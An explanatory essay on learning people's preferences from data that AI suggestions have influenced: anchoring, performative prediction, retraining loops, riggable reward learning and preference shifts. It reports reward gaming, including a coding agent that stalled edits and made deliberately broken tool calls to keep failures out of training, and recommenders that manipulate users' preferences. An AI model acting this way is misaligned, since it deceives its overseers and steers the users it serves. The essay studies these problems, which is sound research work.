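| To avoid everything they do | As badly as possible |
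| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores wants |

The argument against choosing between them runs as follows.

1. For any reward function whatever, some planner produces the observed behaviour, if only the one that ignores the reward. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.
2. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Since p and R together produce the behaviour, no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
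3. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the last three explanations in the table. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
4. Any explanation also has an opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and the planner reverses it back. The opposite is almost equally simple, so simplicity can't even tell a preference from its negation.
5. A sensible explanation has to specify when and how strongly people err, for example why social security numbers affected bids for chocolates more than bids for wine. This makes it longer than the absurd ones.

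The last step is a conjecture, for which Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments. The steps about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But the first step needs neither simplicity nor a conjecture. It implies that whatever an AI system does for the person, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the system's loss is at least half the worst possible.

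People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored how few of these assumptions a learner needs. They tried to learn the planner from data instead of listing biases in advance. They still had to assume, for example, that people are close to noisily rational, or that the learner knows what people wanted in some tasks. A no-suggestion sample can supply such known cases for the office assistant, if the engineers are willing to assume that unaided answers show what organisers want.

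### What random suggestions add

Randomised suggestions supply information that an ordinary log lacks and let engineers separate w from v, but they do not refute the impossibility result. The proof already grants the learner complete knowledge of behaviour, including how a listener would rate every song after every possible suggestion, so no experiment can add to it. The engineers can separate w from v because they make a normative assumption that a number the computer drew at random has no bearing on how good a song is.

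Few people would dispute this assumption, so the impossibility result is no reason to give up on correcting ratings. Goldin and Reck's assumption that people prefer the option they choose under both proposals serves the same purpose. But the result shows that engineers should state such assumptions, because data can't confirm them.

Even with random suggestions, it can be unclear whether a suggestion's pull is a bias or part of what the person wants. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a chocolate auction in which the announcer first mentions either 60 or 0 at random, which raises or lowers a bidder's bid by €10. The bidder may be suffering from anchoring. But a bidder who enjoys naming numbers close to the ones they have just heard, and would pay €10 to do so, would bid exactly the same. In an office, some organisers may likewise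 accept a proposal because they like to follow a common practice, and subtracting the proposal's pull would then remove part of what they want.

In the same auction, the announcer always calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". If "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and "sour" takes €10 off, a person who prefers dark chocolate bids like one who prefers milk. Engineers can't detect this by randomising the numbers, because the words never change. They can vary the words too, but only if they have thought of them as a possible influence. The post argues that further experiments always need such background assumptions. For example, if bidders could choose the announced number, those who enjoy bidding close to it should pick 0 to save money, but this assumes that they want to save money and know how to.

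Another post, *Anchoring vs taste a model*, tries to distinguish biases from tastes by looking at how people think. Someone offers £3 for a chocolate bar after watching a wheel stop at £100, but £1 if it stopped at £0.01. The same person offers £3 for a bar with nuts and £1 for one without. The behaviour has the same form in both cases. If the person treats the nuts, but not the wheel, as a reason for the price, we can call the effect of the nuts a taste and the effect of the wheel a bias. This assumes that people's own view of what is relevant should decide the matter.

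Engineers can't directly observe whether organisers like following proposals or did so by accident, but they can ask. After the trial, the assistant could tell organisers that it had picked its proposal at random, and ask whether they want to keep their choice. Their answers would help to distinguish the two cases. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions affects how people judge their own values, so the engineers would also have to vary the wording and order of that question.

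## Retraining on answers the system has already influenced

The corrections described so far apply to a fixed log. But companies train the next model on the log. The new model makes different suggestions, and people's responses to those go into the next log. Cursor repeats this cycle as often as every five hours for its coding agent. In such a retraining loop, an error in the suggestions can fade, persist or grow, depending on how strongly the suggestions influence people and what else distorts the data.

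### An error passed from round to round

Suppose a music app predicts 4 stars for a song that listeners would rate 3 stars unaided. If the anchor weight w is 0.4, listeners who see the prediction give the song 3.4 stars on average. The engineers retrain the model on these ratings, so it now predicts 3.4. Listeners respond with 3.16, which becomes the next prediction. With linear anchoring, where each response is a mixture of the person's own value v and the suggestion s, the error in every round is w times the previous one:

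next s − v = w·(s − v)

An error of one star falls below a tenth of a star after three rounds at w = 0.4 and after 22 rounds at w = 0.9. Retraining eventually removes the error as long as w is below 1, even if nobody has measured the anchoring.

This works only if nothing else distorts the ratings or predictions. Suppose the company adds 0.3 stars to every prediction because optimistic predictions get more plays. With a constant bias b in each round, the error stops changing when it equals w times itself plus b, which happens at

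b / (1 − w) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The app then predicts 3.5 stars for the three-star song, and listeners give it 3.2. Engineers who compare predictions with ratings see a gap of only 0.3 stars, although the true error is 0.5.

The gap can also disappear. Suppose the company adds nothing, but listeners who dislike a song often skip it without rating it, which raises the recorded average by 0.3 stars. The error again settles at 0.5 stars, but this time the recorded average is 3.5, as predicted, so the engineers have no sign that anything is wrong.

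The loop multiplies a constant bias by 1/(1 − w), which is about 1.7 at w = 0.4 and 10 at w = 0.9. At w = 0.9, a bias of 0.05 stars would grow to 0.5 stars.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their main tool is the distribution map D, which assigns to each model θ the distribution of data the company would collect after deploying that model. In the music app, the model is a single number, the predicted rating for the song. The ratings average 3.4 under D(4) and 3.8 under D(5).

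The sensitivity e of the map limits how much the data can change when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this change by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Raising the prediction by one star moves every rating by 0.4 stars, so e is 0.4.

In each round of retraining, the engineers choose the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model brought about:

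θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty, for model θ on data point z. Whether this process settles down depends on two properties of the loss. Strong convexity, m, is the least by which the slope of the loss rises for each unit that the model moves away from its best value. Smoothness, L, is the most by which the slope can change when the data move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if

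e < m/L

then retraining converges to a single model from any starting point. That model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged. Each round reduces the distance to it to at most eL/m of what it was.

The proof compares what happens when engineers retrain on data from two different models.

1. If the models are a distance d apart, their data are at most e·d apart.
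2. The new model trained on the first dataset has a slope of zero there, because it is the best model for those data. On the second dataset, its slope is at most L·e·d.
3. By strong convexity, a slope that small means that the new model is at most L·e·d/m away from the best model for the second dataset.

If eL/m is below 1, the two retrained models are therefore closer together than the two original ones. Repeated retraining brings them arbitrarily close, so all starting points lead to the same stable model.

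For the music app, we can use half the squared error as the loss. Its slope is the prediction minus the rating, so m and L are both 1. The condition becomes w < 1, and the error shrinks by the factor w, as in the direct calculation.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Something similar would happen with a navigation app if all drivers took a side road when the app predicted light traffic there and avoided it when the app predicted heavy traffic. Each retrained model would predict the opposite of the last one, and each would be wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) derives stability without these conditions for algorithms that minimise regret, which roughly means that over time they do almost as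 well as the best fixed model in hindsight.

### A stable model can still be wrong

A model that retraining no longer changes fits the data it helped to create. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish this fit from performative optimality, which means having the lowest loss of all models when each is tested on the data it helps to create. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their arithmetic also works for the office assistant.

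Suppose that without the assistant, 70% of organisers would share the notes from project meetings and 30% would share those from personnel meetings. For each type of meeting, the assistant displays its estimate of this percentage. For every 10 points the estimate is above or below 50%, the percentage who actually share moves 2 points in the same direction. The table gives the results for project meetings, and those for personnel meetings mirror them.

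| Model | Displayed estimate | Organisers who then share | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches unaided choices | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model that correctly estimates unaided choices has the highest loss. The optimal model exaggerates even the choices organisers go on to make by 6 points, but it makes those choices more uniform and therefore easier to predict. An engineer who wants to know unaided preferences should not aim for either stability or optimality.

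The stable and optimal models are close when suggestions have little influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Ke/m, where K is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit.

Engineers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it has influenced and seeing if it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking whether the model is optimal is much harder, because it means comparing the model with every alternative on the data that alternative would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) likens stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them.

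Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also divide a new model's loss into two parts. The first is its loss on the data the company has now. The second is the change in that loss once the model is running and people respond to it. A company can reduce the first part by learning what people are like, and the second by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Steering can be unintentional. Suppose two versions of the music app both predict a rating one star too high. The first displays the prediction in small print, and w is 0.4. The second displays a message that listeners with the same taste love the song, and w is 0.9. The visible gap between prediction and rating is (1 − w) times the true error, so it is 0.6 stars in the first version and 0.1 in the second. A team that chooses the version with the smaller gap will pick the forceful wording, even though its prediction is just as wrong.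 That choice also makes later errors fade more slowly and increases the effect of any constant bias.

### Influence that exceeds taste

Linear anchoring can't move a rating past the suggestion, but a prediction can move behaviour past the predicted value. If an app displays a song prominently because it predicts many plays, the prominence can bring more plays than predicted.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies such cases by splitting the response into two parts:

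response = α·q + β·(prediction)

Here q is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a song. Linear anchoring is the case where α = 1 − w and β = w, but β can also be greater than 1. Suppose a song would get 10 plays an hour on its merits, and each predicted play adds 1.2 more through better placement. If the model first predicts 10 plays, the song gets 22. Retraining on that result raises the prediction to 22, which leads to 36.4 plays, and the numbers keep growing.

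Engineers can stop this by adding a penalty for large predictions to the loss, which is called regularisation. With a penalty of strength δ, each new prediction is the average response divided by 1 + δ, and the predictions settle if β is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the prediction for this song settles at 10/(2 − 1.2) = 12.5 plays, and the prediction for a song that deserves 20 plays settles at 25. Both predictions are higher than the songs deserve, but the better song ranks first. Hardt concludes that even if clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on their quality, retraining eventually ranks the items in order of quality.

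That conclusion requires β to be the same for every item. Hardt also analyses cases where β varies, in which the order can change. Suppose a song that deserves 10 plays has a β of 0.2, and a song that deserves 8 appears on the home screen and has a β of 0.5. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 10/0.8 = 12.5 and 8/0.5 = 16, so the worse song permanently ranks first. Real apps give some items far more prominence than others, so this problem is probably common.

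### Evidence from recommender systems

Outside researchers rarely get the data to follow a real recommender system through many rounds of retraining. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, whose results depend heavily on how the simulated people behave.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change. In each round, every user picks one item they haven't used before. Users know their own tastes almost perfectly but favour items near the top of the list, so an item in tenth place has only about a sixth of the appeal it would have in first. The paper compares four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes.

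When the team trained each system only once and ran it for 50 rounds, similar users at first chose slightly more of the same items than they would have with ideal recommendations, but this excess soon disappeared. When the team retrained the systems in each of 90 rounds, the excess kept growing for all four methods, but users did not benefit correspondingly more from their choices. Users whose choices had converged the most generally benefited the least. Since tastes were fixed, the convergence came only from which items the system displayed and in what order. A company that saw only the log could easily conclude that its users had similar tastes.

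In a longitudinal simulation by Zhou and colleagues, feeding anchored ratings back into the system made its predictions less accurate over time and its users' choices less relevant and less varied. Large biases did disproportionately more harm than small ones, as one would expect from the factor 1/(1 − w).

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) also lets tastes change. It assumes that a user's tastes are always a little more extreme than the system estimates. If the system puts the chance that someone likes a jazz track at 60%, the true chance might be 62%. By the time the system's estimate reaches 62%, the true chance has risen to 64%. For items the user is likely to reject, the chance falls in the same way.

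The team represents the system's information about a user as a list of numbers, one for each item feature, and proves that this list moves further from zero in every round. It stays the same only if every number is zero, meaning the user has no preferences. In simulations with 100,000 artificial items, and with real data on films and songs, a user's chance of liking an item drifted towards 0 or 1. The system also increasingly recommended a rare type of item to users interested in it, even when only one item in a thousand was of that type.

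The proof assumes that every part of a user's taste moves with the system's estimate, whereas Hardt's more reassuring theorem assumes that some part does not. In Hardt's formula, Kalimeris and colleagues roughly describe a user with α = 0 and β above 1, so retraining has no stable signal to recover. The more accurate assumption probably differs between, say, a taste for jazz and a food allergy, and only measurements can settle which one applies.

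Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook, with 37,000 users in each of two groups. Before the experiment, over a quarter of the videos these users saw in an average week contained borderline nudity. For one group, the team cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, this group saw fewer of them and interacted with videos up to 2% more. The experiment shows that the platform could reduce this content without losing engagement, but not that recommendations had increased people's appetite for it, because nobody measured what they had wanted before or would have chosen unaided.

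The most detailed recent simulation, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), starts from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The team retrained each of eight recommendation methods monthly for two simulated years, and varied how many of the users' choices came from the recommendations, from none to all.

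On the Amazon data, one method raised the concentration of purchases from 0.71 to 0.95 as this share went from none to all. On this scale, 0 means all items sell equally well, and a value near 1 means a few items account for almost all sales. Three of the methods more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. On the Last.fm data, the overlap between users rose by at most 15%, and one method slightly reduced it. The damage from a loop depends on the method and the market, so a company can't infer it from someone else's study.

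Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each simulated person's choices became less varied over the two years. They attribute this to the feedback loop, but it happened whatever share of choices came from recommendations, even when none did. When the simulated people chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were either generally popular or ones they had chosen before, which could narrow their choices without any recommender.

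### Working backwards through the loop

Retraining also provides some of the information needed to undo its effects. Engineers can't separate w from v if a single model always displays its best guess. But a retrained model makes a new prediction for the same song, and this variation can be enough to separate them.

Hardt proves that three successive models reveal the strength of the influence. In the first example, the predictions were 4, 3.4 and 3.16 stars. The first change was −0.6 and the second −0.24, so

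w = −0.24 / −0.6 = 0.4

v = (3.4 − 0.4 × 4) / (1 − 0.4) = 3

The engineers can skip the remaining rounds and use 3 stars as the answer. The method works even when retraining would never converge, as long as the predictions change from one round to the next.

It is fragile, though, because it treats every change in the ratings as an effect of the predictions. Suppose listeners tire of the song between the two rounds, and their own value falls from 3 stars to 2.9. The third prediction is then 3.10 instead of 3.16, so the formulas give v = 2.8 and raise the estimate of w from 0.4 to 0.5. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the influence when tastes or the strength of the influence vary over time.

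The formulas can't distinguish a bias that is the same in every round from taste. If dissatisfied listeners skip the rating and so raise the recorded average by 0.3 stars, the predictions are 4, 3.7 and 3.58. The formulas then correctly give w = 0.4 but overestimate v at 3.5.

Engineers can reduce distortion caused by what the system displays if, before retraining, they weight each response using the recorded probability of displaying the item. Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting in their simulation with repeated retraining and found that it could make users' choices both less alike and more beneficial, but they left a full test for later. They also warn against choosing between models on held-out data from the same log, because such data favour models that resemble the one in use when the data were collected. A company that does this may reject a corrected model because it disagrees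 with the biased one.

### Retraining a chatbot on new comparisons

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback often repeat the process. Raters compare the new chatbot's answers, and the company fits the next reward model to their choices.

Retraining is meant to fix a problem known as overoptimisation. A reward model is reliable only for the kinds of answers it was trained on. A chatbot trained against it for long enough produces unusual answers that score highly but that people dislike. If raters judge those answers in the next round, the reward model can learn to give them low scores.

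Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this kind of retraining over four rounds. They used a small language model and replaced the human raters with a much larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. After only one round, the chatbot's true score turned negative once the chatbot had moved far enough from its starting version. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

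Two design choices mattered most. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the chatbot from its original version each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's version, because chatbots that continued from an overoptimised version did not recover, even though the reward model had since improved.

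Wolf and colleagues point out that this loop is a case of performative prediction, with the reward model as θ and the chatbot's answers as the data. But the convergence theorem generally doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the answers. Suppose the reward model gives a cautious answer 0.50 and a cheerful one 0.51. A chatbot trained hard enough will nearly always give the cheerful answer. If the next reward model lowers the cheerful answer's score by 0.02, the retrained chatbot will switch to the cautious one. This tiny change in the reward model changes almost all the data, so e would have to be large to describe the distribution map. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally lack.

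The loop improved the chatbot in the experiment, so this doesn't prove that it must fail. But the experiment included only one of the ways suggestions distort data, namely that the chatbot determines which answers get judged. The simulated rater applied the same standard in every round. Human raters who read hundreds of cheerful answers may come to expect cheerfulness or grow tired of it, and either change would affect the next reward model. A company using human raters should therefore probably expect worse results.

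### Monitoring a system after launch

A wrong model can be stable and can predict recorded responses perfectly, so engineers need data other than responses to the system's suggestions. The simplest source is a permanent no-suggestion sample, a small random share of occasions on which the system makes no suggestion, even after retraining.

Such a sample also lets engineers estimate the effect of deploying each version of the office assistant, by comparing its users' choices with unaided ones. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework can't define this effect, because they never consider the case where no model is running. Engineers can also retrain on the unaided answers alone, so that the model's own suggestions don't influence its training data, at least until those suggestions have changed what people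 want.

To detect such changes, the company needs two samples of choices made without a suggestion. One comes from a fixed group of organisers who never see suggestions, and the other from regular users at randomly chosen meetings where the assistant makes none. If 56% of the first group share their notes and 59% of the second do, the assistant has probably shifted preferences by 3 percentage points. The company may underestimate the shift if organisers in the first group pick up the habits of colleagues who use the assistant. It also needs thousands of organisers in each group to detect a shift this small.

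A second check is to run two suggestion policies on randomly assigned groups and estimate unaided preferences from each group separately. Because the groups start out alike, a correction that works should give the same estimate for both. Suppose the engineers once measured that a proposal to share raises sharing by 9 points, and now assume that a proposal for privacy lowers it by 9. In the group that sees proposals to share, 65% share, so the corrected estimate is 56%. In the group that sees proposals for privacy, 40% share, so the corrected estimate is 49%. The estimates differ by 7 points, so the correction must be wrong for at least one policy. About 750 organisers per group are enough to detect a 7-point difference.

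The engineers have to choose the correction before they look at the results. If they instead fit it to these two groups, as with the earlier log-odds estimate of 53%, the groups agree only because the engineers chose the pull that makes them agree.

Even a correction fixed in advance can pass the check and still be wrong if both groups share the same bias. Suppose the music app shows one group a prediction of 2 stars and another a prediction of 5, and their recorded ratings average 3.2 and 4.4. With w = 0.4, the correction gives an unaided rating of 4.0 for both groups. But if both recorded averages are 0.3 stars too high because dissatisfied listeners skip the rating, the true unaided rating is 3.5. Listeners who are shown no suggestion may skip ratings for the same reason, so the engineers should follow up with that sample until nearly everyone in it has answered.

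The company should repeat both checks after any retraining that noticeably changes the suggestions. It should also repeat them whenever it changes the wording or layout, since either can change w. If the acceptance rate rises while unaided choices stay the same, the new version may be more persuasive without being any better at predicting what people want.

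## Keeping the system from steering the answers it learns from

In a retraining loop, suggestions can change people even though the model is only fitted to their responses. The risk is greater when engineers train a system to get as many suggestions accepted as possible over time, because it can do that by making people easier to please.

Suppose one version of the office assistant tailors each proposal to the organiser and the meeting, and organisers accept 75% of its proposals every month. Another version always proposes sharing the notes. Organisers accept 65% of those proposals in the first month, but they get used to sharing and accept 75% in the second month, 85% in the third and 95% from then on. With 100 proposals a month, the tailored version gets 900 acceptances in a year and the other version gets 1,080. People change more slowly than in this invented example, but even a small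 lasting change can earn the second version more acceptances if the system runs for long enough.

This strategy can arise without anyone programming it and without the assistant intending to influence anyone. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours, and the training algorithm makes those followed by more reward more likely. Acceptances rise after repeated proposals to share, so the algorithm strengthens those proposals, even if the organisers have adapted to the assistant rather than the other way round.

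### Learning processes that the learner can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to aim for while already acting on what they have learned. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so the child earns 10 points if the parent answers "banker" and 1 point if the parent answers "doctor".

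A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. If the agent follows policy π, the expected conclusion is a weighted average of the reward functions:

Σ P(h | π) · P(R | h) · R, summed over every history h and reward function R

The process is riggable if the agent can change this average by changing its policy, and unriggable if it can't. It is uninfluenceable if the history matters only as evidence about facts that the agent cannot change:

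P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over every possible environment μ

Here the environment μ includes what each parent would say. Whether the child's learning process is riggable depends on what those answers might be.

| What the parents would say | Kind of process | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
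| Each says either, independently and with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is 50% with either parent, but when they disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

When an office assistant infers an organiser's wishes from a single response to its proposal, the process is riggable because the choice of proposal affects the conclusion. The assistant will conclude that the organiser wants to share in 65% of cases if it proposes sharing, and in 40% if it proposes privacy. If sharing also earns it more reward, it gains by proposing sharing, which makes that conclusion more likely.

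A riggable process can even make an agent give up reward. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. But if both choices are scored by the same career, whichever it is, asking the father would have been 1 point better.

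Unriggable processes avoid this waste, but an agent may still be able to manipulate them. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program whose colour is decided by a coin toss and which is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory stays at 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

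The team also tested the career example in a small grid. A simulated robot starts next to some money, which is worth 10 points to a banker, and a stethoscope, which is worth 1 point to a doctor. The robot loses 0.1 points per move. The father is one square away and the mother two, and the robot asks a parent by entering their square. The mother's answer counts as correct. The table compares the ordinary robot with one that uses a counterfactual process, in which the right career is whatever the mother would say if the robot went straight to her.

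| What the parents would say | What the ordinary robot does | Reward it expects | True reward | Counterfactual robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either, with equal probability | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

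In the first case, the mother always gives the same answer, so asking her is pointless. But the ordinary robot's learning process settles on "banker" only after she says it, so the robot makes four extra moves to ask her. In the second case, the process does not settle on a reward function until the robot asks someone, and until then it values the money at half of 10 points. Asking would lead to a reward function worth at most 1 point, so the robot avoids the question.

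Cursor's coding agent, a commercial system, learned to avoid unwelcome feedback in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues trained it on users' reactions, with a reward that depended partly on the edits it made. The agent learned to postpone risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It made far fewer edits until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. The engineers had also been discarding examples in which it called a software tool incorrectly. The agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

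### What the person would have chosen without a suggestion

The counterfactual process fixes a default policy in advance, which removes the agent's incentive to rig the learning process. The agent's goal is whatever the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed that default. Its real actions can't change that conclusion, although they may provide evidence about it.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward written on paper in an envelope. If engineers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write there in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, forging the note doesn't help, because a forged note contains no information about what the person would have written.

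For the office assistant, the natural default is to make no suggestion. The engineers would reward a proposal if it matched what the organiser would have chosen without one, whether or not the organiser accepted it. They can't observe that choice once the organiser has seen a proposal, but they can predict it with a model trained on the sample of cases where the assistant made no suggestion. Making its proposals more persuasive then wouldn't increase the assistant's reward.

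However, "no suggestion" is hard to define precisely. Regular users may share notes out of habit even when the assistant stays silent, so the engineers might instead ask what the organiser would choose if they had never used the assistant. A group that never sees suggestions can provide an estimate, but the question may have no clear answer. For example, the assistant may have introduced a kind of task list that the organiser would never have thought of.

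Armstrong and colleagues point out that the designers have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" rigorously in advance. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Yet Cursor's engineers could repair their reward only because they were free to change it. A company therefore has to choose between a fixed definition that may be wrong and a correctable one that the system may be able to influence.

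### When preferences change

The counterfactual remedy protects the preferences a person would have had without the system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether those are the right preferences to protect. They extend the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step for reward, so that the person's reward function can change, including through the agent's actions.

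In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the idea at first, so the first showing scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after two showings and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, the policy that maximises this total is therefore to convert him and keep him converted. Recommender systems that maximise long-term clicks pursue roughly this objective, since they count each click according to what the user wants at the time.

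Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him in this case. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, it will try to convert him back. Retraining doesn't necessarily help, because once Bob has been converted back, he will again say he wants the material.

Acting on a person's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life (−10 points per step), but the assistant keeps him at it because his former self would have approved.

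The team compared eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when preferences change.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end, looking back | Ignores earlier objections, so manipulation can pay within one step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences and can make the person unhappy |
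| Natural shifts | That of the person they would have become without the system | Can still allow harmful influence, and gives up on improving preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how preferences develop | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Short-sighted | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
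| Privileged | That of one version of the person, which the designers consider right | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous benefit | That of every version the person could become | Often permits nothing but inaction |

All eight objectives either allow bad influence or are too cautious to be useful. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles the final objective, because people judge each answer after it has affected them. The team's own proposal, the objective of unambiguous benefit, allows an action plan only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In the conspiracy example, this leaves only doing nothing.

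These examples are tiny, and the team built them to expose weaknesses, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. On the other hand, the analysis assumes that the system's designers know exactly what people want and how their wishes change, when in practice they would have to estimate both.

### Which changes are legitimate?

The figures for Bob and the conspiracy theories would also fit a reluctant piano pupil who hates the first lesson and later loves playing. Many people would say that Bob's new preferences shouldn't count because the system manipulated him, but the figures don't show that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone sometimes can't determine which preferences a system should serve.

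Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Some try to remove any incentive to influence preferences, which avoids the need to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Carroll and colleagues object that influence can be the purpose of a system, as with a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues against judging a system by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, because a system can pass that test by shaping what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports Kanwal and Tran's broader view that the central task of alignment is to regulate how AI systems influence the development of human preferences.

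Another approach is to look at why the answers changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when a person's moral judgments vary over time, a system should follow the changes that reflect well-formed preferences. It may be right to ignore a change if the person has stopped considering all the information in front of them. The paper suggests reweighting the data to account for legitimate changes, and using methods that tolerate noise when answers merely fluctuate. Engineers who see only the answers can't tell which treatment is appropriate.

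Looking at what caused people's new preferences seems more promising than asking whether they approve of them, since a converted Bob would approve. But someone still has to decide which causes are acceptable, and whether mere habit is one of them. A company could let users decide in advance how they are willing to be influenced, for instance whether they want the assistant to encourage openness. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about influence, and suggest adding them.

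### Shorter and longer horizons

One simple remedy is to shorten the horizon, the period over which the system is trained to maximise reward. In the example at the start of this section, the version that always proposes sharing has fewer total acceptances after one or two months, the same number after three and more after four. Training an assistant to maximise acceptances over a single month therefore does not favour that version.

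Carroll and colleagues show that the horizon has three separate effects. A system with a short horizon can't learn forms of influence that take longer than that. It also has less time to benefit from influence that lowers its reward at first, as with Bob. But it doesn't account for the harm that influence does later. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes users distrust the recommendations, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

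The team also proved a result for the opposite extreme, where the person can have only two reward functions and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always cause the change.

A company should therefore choose the horizon based on which influence worries it most. A short horizon guards against the office assistant slowly changing people's habits, but not against it sending a misleading message that gets an immediate click.

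### Penalising preference shifts

Engineers can keep a long planning horizon if they penalize the system for changes in users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating these changes before a recommender is launched. They train a model on past recommendations and users' choices to predict how a user's preferences will develop, then use it to simulate users of the new recommender.

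The team defines a few changes in users' preferences that seem safe, rather than defining harmful ones, and penalises departures from them. One is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if recommendations were random, which approximates having no recommender. The new system gets a reward for engagement and for choosing items that the user would also have liked with each of these two sets of preferences.

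The table shows the results for simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew.

| How much users value the items they choose | Trained for long-term engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By their current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

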